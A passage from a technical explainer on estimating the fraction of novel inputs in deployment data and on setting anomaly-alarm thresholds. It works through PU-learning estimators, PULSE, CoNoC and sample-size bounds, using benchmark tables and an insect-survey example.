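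Garg and colleagues also varied the share of novel inputs, but they left out small shares for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates there. Those small shares are the ones that matter to a team whose inputs are mostly familiar.

### When irreducibility fails

Zhu and colleagues violated irreducibility in four standard datasets by moving 10% or 20% of the known class into the novel class. They measured the error with and without thinning, which uses outside information to discard some deployment inputs. The table gives absolute errors in points, averaged over novel shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The thinning figures for the standard datasets use labels from a related population. The TIcE method uses decision trees to search for an anchor set.

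| Estimator | Gamma rays | Gamma rays, thinned | Standard datasets | Standard datasets, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 4.5 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Elkan and Noto | 3.4 | 2.7 | 14.6 | 9.9 |
| Kernel method | 16.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| TIcE | 9.5 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 |

Across ten set-ups and four estimators, the original methods underestimated the novel share on average in 37 of 40 cases. Thinning removes most of this systematic error. With it, the average estimate was too low in 22 cases and too high in 18.

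The results for each share are more informative than the averages. The overlap term is proportional to π, so it should shrink as novel inputs become rarer. The errors of DEDPUL without thinning follow this pattern. In the next table, a minus sign means the estimated novel share was too low on average.

| Dataset | π = 90% | π = 75% | π = 50% | π = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | −7.5 | −6.3 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
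| Landsat | −6.6 | −6.0 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Shuttle | −5.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | −7.6 | −5.8 | −3.2 | +2.3 |

At a novel share of 25%, the error has switched from downward to upward on three of the four datasets, so removing a downward bias no longer helps. Thinning increased DEDPUL's error on three of the four, for example from 2.3 to 4.6 points on the digits. A team with a small novel share could therefore pay for outside information and get a worse estimate.

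Elkan and Noto's method, by contrast, underestimated the novel share on the digits by 25.0 points when the true share was 25%. It would have made the same error by reporting no novel inputs.

Regrouping can bias the estimates upward by a large amount. In a test where irreducibility held and 25% of inputs were novel, regrouped versions of three of the estimators overestimated the novel share by about 28 percentage points, putting it at more than half.

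### Separating noise from bias by adding data

Sampling error should halve when the sample size quadruples, while bias from overlap should not change. Yao and colleagues report errors for nine real datasets at three total sample sizes, which allows a rough comparison. These are averages over the nine datasets, in percentage points, without regrouping.

| Estimator | 800 inputs | 1,600 inputs | 3,200 inputs |
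|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 21.3 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| KM1 | 19.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| KM2 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| AlphaMax | 12.3 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Elkan and Noto | 32.5 | 31.0 | 29.8 |

The ROC method's error falls almost exactly as noise would, partly because its built-in allowance shrinks at the same rate. If that trend continued, reducing the error to half a point would take about 1.4 million inputs. Elkan and Noto's method hardly improves, so most of its error is bias, which more data won't fix. KM2 and AlphaMax also improve slowly, and their errors are still above 10 points at the largest size.

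### What the errors would mean for a 1% share

If 1% of inputs are novel, an error of one percentage point is as large as the novel share itself. If the errors on images and text carried over unchanged, (TED)ⁿ would be off by 30% of the true share on the digits 1 and 7, by 80% on the film reviews and by 260% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, where BBE would be off by 910%. Errors above 100% must be overestimates, because the lowest possible estimate is zero, which is off by 100%.

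The errors wouldn't carry over unchanged to a novel share of 1%. If an error of 3.5 points at a 50% share came entirely from overlap, it would shrink to 0.07 points at a 1% share, and the relative error would stay at 7%. Noise would grow, however. For a small bin holding a fixed fraction of known inputs, the standard error is about 60% higher at a 1% share than at 50%, because the ratio the team is estimating is nearly twice as large. The classifier would also have less to learn from, because a training sample of 10,000 deployment inputs would contain only 100 novel ones, unlabeled and mixed in with 9,900 known ones.

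None of these studies reports an error for an estimated novel share below 1%. The smallest share is 10% in the nine-estimator comparison, 25% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and 50% in the tables from Garg and colleagues. Liu and colleagues use shares as low as 1% in a separate experiment on alarm thresholds, but there they give the algorithm the true share.

### Newer benchmarks

Recent work hasn't filled this gap. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first benchmark to compare PU methods systematically, but they compare classifiers and treat estimating the share as out of scope. Mielniczuk and colleagues do test an estimator and report that it performs at least as well as its competitors, but the share they estimate is one that shifts between two populations. Kobayashi and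 colleagues use BBE, but say their approach works with any PU estimator.

Wang and colleagues identify a mistake that would inflate an estimated novel share. Many PU experiments take the labelled examples out of the unlabelled sample instead of drawing them separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 larvae are novel, and a taxonomist identifies half of the 900 known ones and removes those 450 to use as the clean sample. The remaining 550 larvae still include all 100 novel ones, so an accurate estimate of their novel share would be 18%, even though the share in the stream is 10%.

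They also object to choosing models with labelled novel examples, and propose instead using the probability that a classifier scores a random known input above a random deployment input. In expectation, this probability ranks classifiers by how well they separate known inputs from novel ones. A team could use it to decide when to stop training, but it barely distinguishes classifiers when few deployment inputs are novel. If one classifier ranks a known input above a novel one 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, their values are 50.4% and 50.3% when 1% of deployment inputs are novel. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, each value has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

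Without a published benchmark for small shares, a survey team can measure the noise on its own data. It splits its unused clean larvae at random, treats one half as the deployment sample and runs the whole procedure, including any classifier training. The true novel share is then zero, so any nonzero estimate is error. If repeated splits often give 3%, an estimate of 3% from a real deployment sample of the same size is no evidence of novel larvae. To check whether the estimator misses novel larvae, the team can leave one of the nine stonefly groups out of the clean sample and add it to the mock deployment sample at 1%. If the estimate is still zero, the estimator would probably also miss a new group that was equally rare and no easier to distinguish from the known ones.

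## What if the known inputs change too?

The estimators described so far all assume that known inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the clean sample. If that assumption is false, the estimated novel share can be large even when no inputs are novel.

Suppose a classifier's training photographs were half cats and half dogs. In deployment, 70% of photographs show cats, 30% show dogs, and none are novel. The ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for cats and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for dogs. A basic estimator takes the lowest ratio as the known share, so it estimates that 60% of the deployment photographs are known and 40% are novel. In effect, it matches the 30 dogs in every hundred photographs with 30 cats, as the training mix implies, and counts the other 40 cats as novel.

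More data would only bring the estimate closer to 40%. Splitting the clean sample in two and looking for a false novel share, as suggested above, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both halves have the same mix.

The error can be even larger when a known group is missing from the deployment sample. Suppose each of BugID's nine stonefly groups made up a ninth of the clean sample, and one was out of season when the team surveyed the stream. That group's ratio would be zero. With 10,000 larvae in each sample and a good classifier, Best Bin Estimation would use that group as its best bin and estimate that every larva in the stream was novel. An AI agent's users could cause the same kind of error by switching from one familiar task to another.

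### Open set label shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that is given photographs of monkeys. Suppose 10% of deployment photographs show monkeys and the rest keep the 70:30 ratio of cats to dogs, so 63% show cats and 27% show dogs. The basic estimator gives a known share of 0.27/0.5 = 54%, and so a novel share of 46% instead of the true 10%.

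Labels on the clean sample can fix this. Training data often come with class labels, which the earlier estimators ignore. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, use them in a follow-up to the work that introduced Best Bin Estimation. In open set label shift, the frequencies of the known classes may change and one new class may appear, but each known class keeps its own input distribution. With k known classes,

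D = π₁K₁ + π₂K₂ + … + π_kK_k + πN,

where K_j is the distribution of inputs in class j and π_j is that class's share of deployment. If there is only one known class, this is the PU learning problem from earlier sections. The motivating example is medical diagnosis, where diseases become more or less common while their symptoms stay the same, and a new disease such as COVID-19 can arrive.

In the monkey example, cat photographs make up 100% of the cat sample and 63% of deployment, so the ratio for cats is 0.63. The ratio for dogs is 0.27, which leaves 10% for the novel class.

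### When the labels are enough

If every class has a positive share, the data can determine the shares only under a condition called weak positivity. This condition requires a set of inputs where novel ones never fall and where the known classes differ enough to be told apart, meaning that no known class's distribution within the set is a weighted combination of the others.

Garg and colleagues show that weak positivity isn't sufficient, using an example with two known classes and five kinds of input. The table below corrects a misplaced decimal point in one entry of the printed version.

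| Kind of input | Known class 1 | Known class 2 | Deployment | Novel class, if π is 40% | Novel class, if π is 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.75% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| D | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.25% | 98.4% |

Both answers reproduce the deployment figures. If the novel share is 40%, the known classes make up 30% each, and no novel inputs are of kinds C or D. If it is 31%, the known classes make up 19% and 50%, and no novel inputs are of kinds A or B. Each answer has a region free of novel inputs, but the data don't show which region is actually free of them. A method that returns the smallest possible novel share would give 31% even if the truth were 40%. With a single known class this couldn't happen, because the existence of such a region would determine π.

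Garg and colleagues prove that either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Strong positivity requires each known class to have an anchor set, a region where only that class occurs. In the insect survey, each of the nine groups would need some photographs that couldn't show anything else. Separability requires that novel inputs never fall where known ones do. The nine groups can then resemble one another, as long as no group's distribution is a combination of the others.

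### How PULSE works

Under strong positivity, a team could estimate each known class's share separately and subtract the total from 100%, as Sanderson and Scott did. But each estimate tends to be slightly too high, and the errors add up. If the estimates for 85 classes were each 0.35 points too high, a novel share of 30% would be estimated as roughly zero.

PULSE, the algorithm from Garg and colleagues, uses the separate estimates only to work out the mix of known classes. It then estimates the novel share in one step:

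1. Split the clean sample and the deployment sample into training and held-out parts.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the known classes apart.
3. Estimate each known class's share of deployment with Best Bin Estimation, using the classifier's output for that class as the score.
4. Divide each of these estimates by their total, so that they add up to 100%. This gives the mix of known classes in deployment.
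5. Resample the clean sample so that it has the same mix.
6. Treat the resampled data as the clean sample in an ordinary PU problem. Estimate the novel share by alternating between Best Bin Estimation and training, as (TED)ⁿ does.
7. Multiply the mix by the estimated known share to get each class's share of deployment.

The algorithm also combines its two classifiers into one that assigns each deployment input to a known class or to the novel class.

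Step 4 cancels any error that inflates all the classes in the same proportion. Suppose the estimates in the monkey example are 66% for cats and 29% for dogs, instead of 63% and 27%. Subtracting them from 100% gives a novel share of 5%. Dividing each by their total gives a mix of 69.5% cats and 30.5% dogs, which is close to the true 70:30.

The remaining error raises the final estimate. Dogs make up 30.5% of the resampled data and 27% of deployment, so with unlimited data step 6 would give a novel share of about 12%. Any error in the mix has this effect, because if one class's proportion is too low, another's must be too high, and that class then looks underrepresented in deployment.

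Many known classes also require many labelled examples. Garg and colleagues prove that the class estimates converge if the classifier has a pure top bin for every known class. If the number of classes doubles, keeping the clean-sample term in their error bound constant takes about eight times as many labelled examples.

### How well PULSE estimates the share

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets. They hid some classes in each and gave the remaining classes different random frequencies in the two samples. The table shows average errors in the estimated novel share, in percentage points.

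| Dataset | Known classes | True novel share | PULSE | Separate class estimates | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 9 | 21.5% | 0.8 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85 | 29.8% | 7.8 | 29.8 | 4.6 |
| Entity30 photographs | 24 | 39.4% | 5.4 | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 16 | 37.3% | 6.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
| Mouse cells (Tabula Muris) | 28 | 63.7% | 5.8 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
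| Breast tumours (BreakHis) | 6 | 27.1% | 5.4 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Skin diseases (Dermnet) | 18 | 31.3% | 4.3 | 31.3 | 8.3 |

PULSE had the smallest error on every dataset except CIFAR-100. On four datasets, the error from separate class estimates equals the novel share, so that approach apparently detected no novel inputs. Elkan and Noto's method usually underestimates the novel share, but its error on CIFAR-10 is larger than the share itself, so it must have overestimated there, as we would expect from the cats-and-dogs example.

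The comparison also included several neural-network methods designed for new classes. These methods don't estimate the novel share, so Garg and colleagues used the fraction of inputs each one flagged as novel. On CIFAR-10, those fractions were off by 12 to 21 percentage points.

All the novel shares in the table are above 20%. The smallest share tested seems to be about 11%, in a set of face photographs where people over 70 were the novel class. PULSE's error there was about 1 point. At the other extreme, its error reached 17.9 points when 77% of newsgroup posts were novel.

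Starting from a pre-trained network reduced PULSE's error on Entity30 from 5.4 points to 0.2. But the pre-training images came from ImageNet, which Entity30 is also drawn from, so they probably included examples of the "novel" kinds.

### Assuming a form for the novel class

PULSE doesn't provide a confidence interval, and it can be biased when the classes overlap everywhere. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, replace the requirement for pure regions with an assumption about how the classes' densities are related. If k₀ is the density of one known class, every other class must have a density of the form

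k_j(x) = k₀(x) · exp(a_j + b_j · φ(x)),

where φ(x) is a list of features that the analyst chooses, and a_j and b_j are constants to be estimated. The method is called semiparametric because k₀ can have any shape. Normal distributions with the same spread and different means fit the model when φ(x) is x itself.

The novel class must have this form too, which makes its share identifiable. This requirement rules out the alternative answers described earlier, because they move some known inputs into the novel component, and a blend of classes doesn't have this form.

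The method starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current model to calculate the probability that each deployment input belongs to each class, including the novel one.
2. Set each class's share to its average probability over the deployment inputs, and refit the constants by logistic regression with those probabilities as weights.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. The process can stop at a local maximum, so Liu and colleagues recommend trying several starting points. Their 95% confidence interval includes every value of π that fits nearly as well as the best one, meaning that twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84.

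They simulated four normal classes in six dimensions, with 1,200 inputs in each sample and a novel share of 40%. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.0 points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The intervals for the novel share contained the true value in 94% to 95% of runs. These results are a best case because the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes.

Their real dataset describes mobile phones by 20 features and four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the novel class. The true novel share was again 40%. The method estimated 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was slightly closer, but it gave the three known classes shares of 11%, 13% and 37% when each was 20%. With a mix that wrong, PULSE would have reported a novel share of about 67% if step 6 had worked perfectly and the price ranges had been easy to tell apart.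 Its estimate was probably close because two errors happened to cancel.

The theory behind the intervals assumes that the novel share is above zero, so a team can't rely on them to show whether any inputs are novel. Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional data, and cases where the assumed form is wrong, to future work.

### Changes inside a class

Open set label shift assumes that the inputs within each known class stay the same, but a new camera or a new writing style changes them. Suppose a training set contains only cats, half of them photographed by day and half by night, and the split in deployment is 70:30. The lowest ratio is again 0.6, and the estimated novel share is again 40%. The class labels don't help, because every photograph is labelled "cat". If someone had also labelled the time of day, PULSE could treat day cats and night cats as separate classes.

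Often nobody knows which subgroups to label. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) describes a Michigan hospital that turned off a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication, because it raised too many alarms early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients with COVID-19 were a new group, but the mix of other patients had changed too. At first only people with urgent needs came, and later those with planned surgery began to return.

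Without some assumption about how the known inputs change, no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection. Wald and Saria prove this by swapping which inputs count as known and which as novel. Suppose half of the deployment inputs come from distribution A and half from distribution B, and neither matches the clean sample. A could be the changed known inputs and B the novel ones, or the reverse. The data are the same in both cases, so a detector with a 10% error rate in one case has a 90% error rate in the other. If the split were 90:10, the novel share could be either 10% or 90%.

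*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves a similar result for data that satisfy strong positivity. If the distribution of inputs within the known classes can change, an anchor set for every class no longer guarantees better-than-chance detection.

We can estimate the novel share again if known inputs stay within the range of the clean sample and novel inputs always fall outside it. The novel share then equals the outside-support share, however much the frequencies of the known inputs change. In the monkey example, it is 10% whatever the ratio of cats to dogs. If some novel inputs fall inside the range, the outside-support share is too low an estimate, but a change in the mix of known inputs can't make it too high.

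With limited data, a team can't tell exactly where the range ends. A kind of known input too rare to appear in the clean sample might be common in deployment. Wald and Saria therefore assume that rare known inputs stay fairly rare, and call this "Scarcity-of-Unicorns". Under this assumption, if any detector under consideration flags at most a fraction β of the old known inputs, the fraction it flags of the new ones differs by at most ε/2.

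Their method, CoNoC, looks for the detector that flags as many deployment inputs as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of the clean sample. The limit matters because an ordinary known-versus-deployment classifier may learn a change in the known inputs instead of detecting the new ones. In the monkey example, a simple classifier could flag cats and monkeys together, which make up 73% of deployment inputs and 50% of the clean sample. Flagging only monkeys would catch 10% of deployment inputs and none of the clean sample, which separates the two samples less well. If β is 1%, only the second option is allowed.

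The assumption also gives a lower limit on the novel share. Suppose β is 1%, ε is 4% and the detector flags 8% of held-out deployment inputs. It then flags at most 3% of the new known inputs so, ignoring sampling error, at least (8 − 3)/(100 − 3), or about 5.2%, of deployment inputs are novel. If the known inputs hadn't changed, the limit would be about 7.1%.

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on intensive-care records and mouse cells, randomly changing the frequencies of unlabelled subgroups. CoNoC did best on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks novel inputs above known ones in 12 of 15 runs on the hospital data and 6 of 8 on the cells.

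None of the methods estimated the novel share well. It was about 7.5% in the hospital data and ranged from 1% to 24% in the cell data. The fraction that CoNoC flagged was off by an average of 44% of the true share on the hospital data and 76% on the cell data. Elkan and Noto's method, applied to an ordinary classifier, was off by 28% on the hospital data and 660% on the cell data. Always reporting zero would have been off by 100%. Wald and Saria left out novel classes that made up less than 0.2% of the data, because every method did poorly on them.

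Chaudhari and colleagues have since adapted the approach to large neural networks. They report that it recognises novel classes in images and text better than existing methods when the known classes also change, and that it works even when the novel class is small. Their guarantee still holds only if novel inputs never look like known ones.

### Does a new camera make an input novel?

An estimator cannot determine whether a familiar species photographed with a new camera should count as novel. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, point out that deployed models encounter both changes they should handle and new classes they should detect, and that these goals seem to conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly contrasts models that are robust to natural changes with the popular practice of detecting unusual data.

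Whether to count images of known species from the new camera depends on what the estimate is for. A biologist should leave them out when estimating how many larvae belong to species missing from the training data, but an engineer should include them when estimating how often the classifier runs under untested conditions.

That choice determines which known sample to collect. Suppose 20% of deployment photographs come from a new camera, and 5% of the larvae photographed with each camera belong to unfamiliar species. The table shows the results a basic estimator would give with unlimited data, if unfamiliar species never looked like known ones and the two cameras' photographs were easy to tell apart.

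| Known species in the clean sample | Estimated novel share | What counts as novel |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera only | 24% | A new species or the new camera |
| Both cameras, 80% old and 20% new | 5% | A new species |
| Both cameras, half and half | 62% | Nothing meaningful |

The 62% comes from the same error as in the cats-and-dogs example, so adding photographs from the new camera without matching the proportions makes the estimate worse. Image files usually record the camera model, so the biologist can resample the clean photographs to 80:20.

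Nothing in a file records a change in writing style or in the kinds of patients who visit a hospital. In those cases, the team needs known examples from the same period and sources as the deployment sample, and someone has to confirm that each one is of a known kind. If that is impractical, Wald and Saria suggest using data from another site where no new groups are likely to have appeared, such as a second hospital. The team can measure how much more common the first hospital's rare cases are at the second, and use the result as ε if it will assume that its own known inputs have changed no more than that.

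## Can an alarm threshold guarantee that most novel inputs are caught?

The alarm counts from streams A and B gave one equation with two unknowns, the novel share π and recall. A team that knows π can solve the equation for recall:

recall = [share flagged − (1 − π) × false alarm rate] / π.

In stream A, 2% of the larvae were novel, and the detector flagged 6% of all larvae with a false alarm rate of 5%. False alarms on the other 98% of larvae therefore made up 4.9 of the 6 percentage points, so recall was (6 − 4.9)/2, or 55%. This calculation requires no labeled novel larvae. Liu and colleagues do it at every possible threshold and choose the highest one that reaches a target recall.

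Most users of anomaly detectors choose a false alarm rate instead. The usual reason, given in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), is that known inputs are enough to calibrate the false alarm rate, but trading it off against missed inputs requires examples of novel ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that no method can always learn to detect novel inputs from known ones, even if the two never overlap and the method can draw any number of known inputs. It becomes possible under further conditions, such as a fixed minimum distance between the two kinds. Liu and colleagues don't need such a condition because they also have the deployment sample.

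### Setting the threshold by subtraction

Let K(t), D(t) and N(t) be the fractions of known, deployment and novel inputs that score at most t. The mixture equation gives

N(t) = [D(t) − (1 − π)K(t)] / π.

Patra and Sen use the same subtraction to search for the share. Here the team already has π, so it doesn't need irreducibility, and novel inputs may overlap with known ones everywhere. The team chooses q, the fraction of novel inputs it is willing to miss, and then:

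1. scores both samples with a detector, taking care that no known input gets its score from a model trained on it;
2. computes K(t) and D(t) from the two sets of scores;
3. subtracts to estimate N(t);
4. finds the highest observed score at which the estimate of N(t) is at most q, and raises an alarm for every input that scores above it.

Taking the highest such score keeps false alarms as low as the target allows. The table shows an invented survey in which 10% of the larvae are novel. The last column repeats the subtraction for a team that believes 11% are novel.

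| Score at most | Known larvae | Deployment larvae | Novel larvae, if π is 10% | Novel larvae, if π is 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45.1% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 72.3% | 3% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 81.5% | 5% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 96% | 87.6% | 12% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 99% | 92.1% | 30% | 36.3% |

If q is 5%, the threshold is 4. The alarm catches 95% of novel larvae and has a false alarm rate of 10%.

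Small errors in the first two columns of percentages become large errors in the estimate of N(t), because the calculation divides them by π. Suppose 86.9% of larvae in the deployment sample happened to score 5 or lower, instead of 87.6%. The estimate of N(5) would be 5%, so the team would set the threshold at 5 and catch only 88% of novel larvae. With 10,000 larvae in each sample, the estimate of N(5) has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so an error this large would not be unusual.

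### The sample-size theorem

Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough to limit this error. Suppose each sample contains n inputs, and the scores of known and novel inputs have continuous distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, recall is at least 1 − q − ε if

n > ½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − π)/π]².

Here ε is the extra fraction of novel inputs that the alarm may miss because the samples are finite, and δ is the probability that the samples are so unrepresentative that this extra fraction exceeds ε.

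The proof uses Massart's version of the inequality behind Best Bin Estimation. For a sample of n scores, the probability that the observed cumulative curve is more than x away from the true one at any score is at most 2exp(−2nx²). The rest takes three steps:

1. The error in N(t) is at most [error in D(t) + (1 − π) × error in K(t)]/π. If both errors are at most πε/(2 − π), the error in N(t) is at most ε.
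2. The sample size in the theorem keeps each curve within that limit with probability at least √(1 − δ). The samples are independent, so both curves stay within it with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The estimate of N(t) at the chosen threshold is at most q, so the true value is at most q + ε.

The next table sets both ε and δ to 0.05.

| Novel share | Error allowed in each curve | Inputs needed in each sample |
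|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 points | 7,900 |
| 10% | 0.26 points | 315,000 |
| 5% | 0.13 points | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 0.025 points | 34.6 million |

If q is also 5%, these samples guarantee a recall of 90%. To guarantee 95%, a team must split the 5% allowance between q and ε. With 2.5% for each, it needs four times as much data, or about 1.3 million inputs per sample at a 10% share and 138 million at 1%.

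The required sample size grows roughly as 1/π², because when the share π is a tenth as large, the curves must be about ten times as accurate, and sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. The number of novel inputs needed in the deployment sample also grows, from about 31,500 at a 10% share to 346,000 at 1%. If the team had labelled novel inputs, about 740 would give the same guarantee by the same inequality. Without labels, it needs more because it has to find the novel inputs' scores by subtraction.

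This guarantee holds with high probability for the threshold a team actually sets, rather than only on average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for language model monitors, and suggests the high-probability kind when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration examples.

The theorem doesn't limit false alarms. If novel inputs have exactly the same scores as known ones, the algorithm reaches 95% recall by flagging 95% of all inputs. The team can, however, estimate the false alarm rate by measuring it on the clean sample. With probability 1 − δ, the recall guarantee holds and the true false alarm rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √[ln(4/δ)/(2n)]. Guaranteeing both at once raises the number of inputs required at a 10% share from 315,000 to about 366,000, and the margin on the false alarm rate is then about 0.24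 percentage points.

### Dividing a fixed data budget

Suppose a team can afford a fixed total number of inputs. Liu and colleagues choose the division that makes ε smallest, where

ε = (1/π)√[ln(2/δ_D)/(2n_D)] + [(1 − π)/π]√[ln(2/δ_K)/(2n_K)].

The n's are the two sample sizes, and δ_D and δ_K are the parts of δ allotted to each curve. When these parts are equal, the best ratio of deployment to known inputs is (1 − π)^(−2/3). At that ratio, deployment inputs make up 50.2% of the combined sample when the novel share π is 1%, 51.8% when it is 10%, 61% when it is 50% and 82% when it is 90%.

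When novel inputs are rare, errors in the two curves matter almost equally, so an even split is close to ideal. If 10% of inputs are novel, the best split reduces ε by less than 0.1% compared with an even split.

This assumes that both kinds of input take the same effort to obtain, which wouldn't be true in the insect survey. An expert has to identify every larva in the clean sample, while deployment photographs need no labels. Even with unlimited deployment photographs, the formula requires about 60,000 larvae in the clean sample for an ε of 0.05 at a 10% share.

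### When the team has only an upper limit on the share

A team rarely knows π exactly, but Liu and colleagues show that an upper limit π′ is enough if the detector is admissible, meaning that K(t) ≥ D(t) at every score t. Equivalently, the alarm must flag at least as large a fraction of novel inputs as of known ones at every threshold.

If the team uses π′ in place of π, the subtraction gives the same blend of novel and known inputs that makes π unidentifiable:

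N′(t) = (π/π′)N(t) + (1 − π/π′)K(t).

For an admissible detector, known inputs are at least as likely as novel ones to score at or below any given t, so N′(t) is never less than N(t). N′ therefore reaches q at the same score as N or a lower one, and a lower threshold can't reduce recall. The theorem still holds, with π′ in place of π in the sample-size formula.

The cost in false alarms can be very large. In the worked example above, overstating the share by one point moves the threshold from 4 to below 2, and more than half of known larvae raise an alarm. A better detector can't avoid this. At the chosen threshold, (1 − π/π′)K(t) is at most q, so with unlimited data the false alarm rate is at least

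1 − q/(1 − π/π′).

The table applies this to a perfect detector, which gives every novel input a higher score than any known one. The true share of novel inputs is 10% and q is 5%.

| Upper limit used | False alarm rate of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0% |
| 11% | 45% |
| 12% | 70% |
| 15% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% |

Only the ratio of the limit to the true share matters here. If the true share is 1% and the team uses a limit of 10%, it needs 315,000 inputs per sample instead of 34.6 million, but the alarm flags at least 94% of known inputs.

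The measured increase in false alarms was smaller, though still large. Liu and colleagues overstated the share of novel inputs, which was 10%, 20% or 40%, by between 0.2 and 1 percentage point on six datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection. Recall rose by at most 4.7 points, while the false alarm rate rose by up to 24.6 points. For example, on the Shuttle dataset, where the detector was nearly perfect, the false alarm rate was 0.2% when the algorithm used the correct share of 10%, 3.6% when it used 10.4%, and 17.4% when it used 10.8%.

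With unlimited data, the last figure would have been at least 32%. It was lower, probably because noise sometimes pushes the estimated curve below q at a high score, and the algorithm takes the highest score that qualifies.

Admissibility is easier to check than irreducibility because it involves only K and D, and the team has samples of both. But the two curves never differ by more than π, so when π is 1%, the team needs large samples to tell which is higher.

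Some detectors fail the condition badly, including some that, like BugID, use a probability model of the known inputs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) notes that such models, when trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, tend to assign higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. A random house number gets a higher anomaly score than a random new CIFAR-10 image less than 10% of the time. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same reversal for recordings of brain activity. The model gave distorted recordings higher probabilities than normal ones, and the most heavily distorted recordings got the highest probabilities.

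For a reversed detector, overstating the share of novel inputs raises the threshold and lowers recall. If every novel input scored below every known one, setting the threshold with a limit ten times the true share would reduce recall from 95% to 50%, and every known input would still raise an alarm.

The upper limit has to come from outside the two samples, for example from expert knowledge or from people who inspect some deployment inputs.

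### Experiments with a known share

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the nine-measurement data from their comparison of estimators, this time giving it the true novel share. The detector was an isolation forest of 1,000 trees. Each tree used a fifth of the known inputs, so they could score each known input with the trees that hadn't used it. They set q to 5% and left no allowance for ε, so with perfect estimates recall would be 95%. The table gives average recall over 100 runs.

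| Novel share | 100 inputs per sample | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Recall falls short of its target when the deployment sample contains few novel inputs. If 1% of inputs are novel, a sample of 100 contains about one novel input. Each deployment input then raises the estimate of N(t) by 100 percentage points, so the choice of q hardly matters. Average recall was 71.0% whether the target was 90%, 95% or 98%.

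The false alarm rate was also unpredictable at small shares. With a 1% share and 10,000 inputs per sample, the median rate over the 100 runs was 0.6%, but the mean was 5.4% because a few runs had much higher rates. The ideal threshold would have given 1.4%.

Liu and colleagues tried repairing the estimated curve so that it never falls, as Patra and Sen do, and found no overall improvement. The repaired curve can never give a higher threshold than the original, so recall rises, but false alarms do too. In the same setting, recall rose from 91.8% to 98.1%, and the mean false alarm rate from 5.4% to 49.5%.

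The theorem calls for far more data than these experiments needed. With a 10% share and 10,000 inputs per sample, recall was at least 92% in 95 of the 100 runs. The formula requires about 862,000 inputs per sample to guarantee that result. Because the formula covers the worst possible pair of score distributions, a team that meets it will usually do better than the guarantee. A team with less data may still do well, but without a guarantee.

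Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the six UCI datasets and two image collections, again setting q to 5% and supplying the true share. The image collections were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs, with 200 known classes and 800 novel ones.

| Dataset | Inputs per sample | Recall, π = 10% | False alarm rate, π = 10% | Recall, π = 40% | False alarm rate, π = 40% |
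|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 94.3% | 24.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 94.7% | 16.0% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 94.9% | 21.6% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 94.2% | 44.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 67.3% |
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 94.8% | 85.0% |
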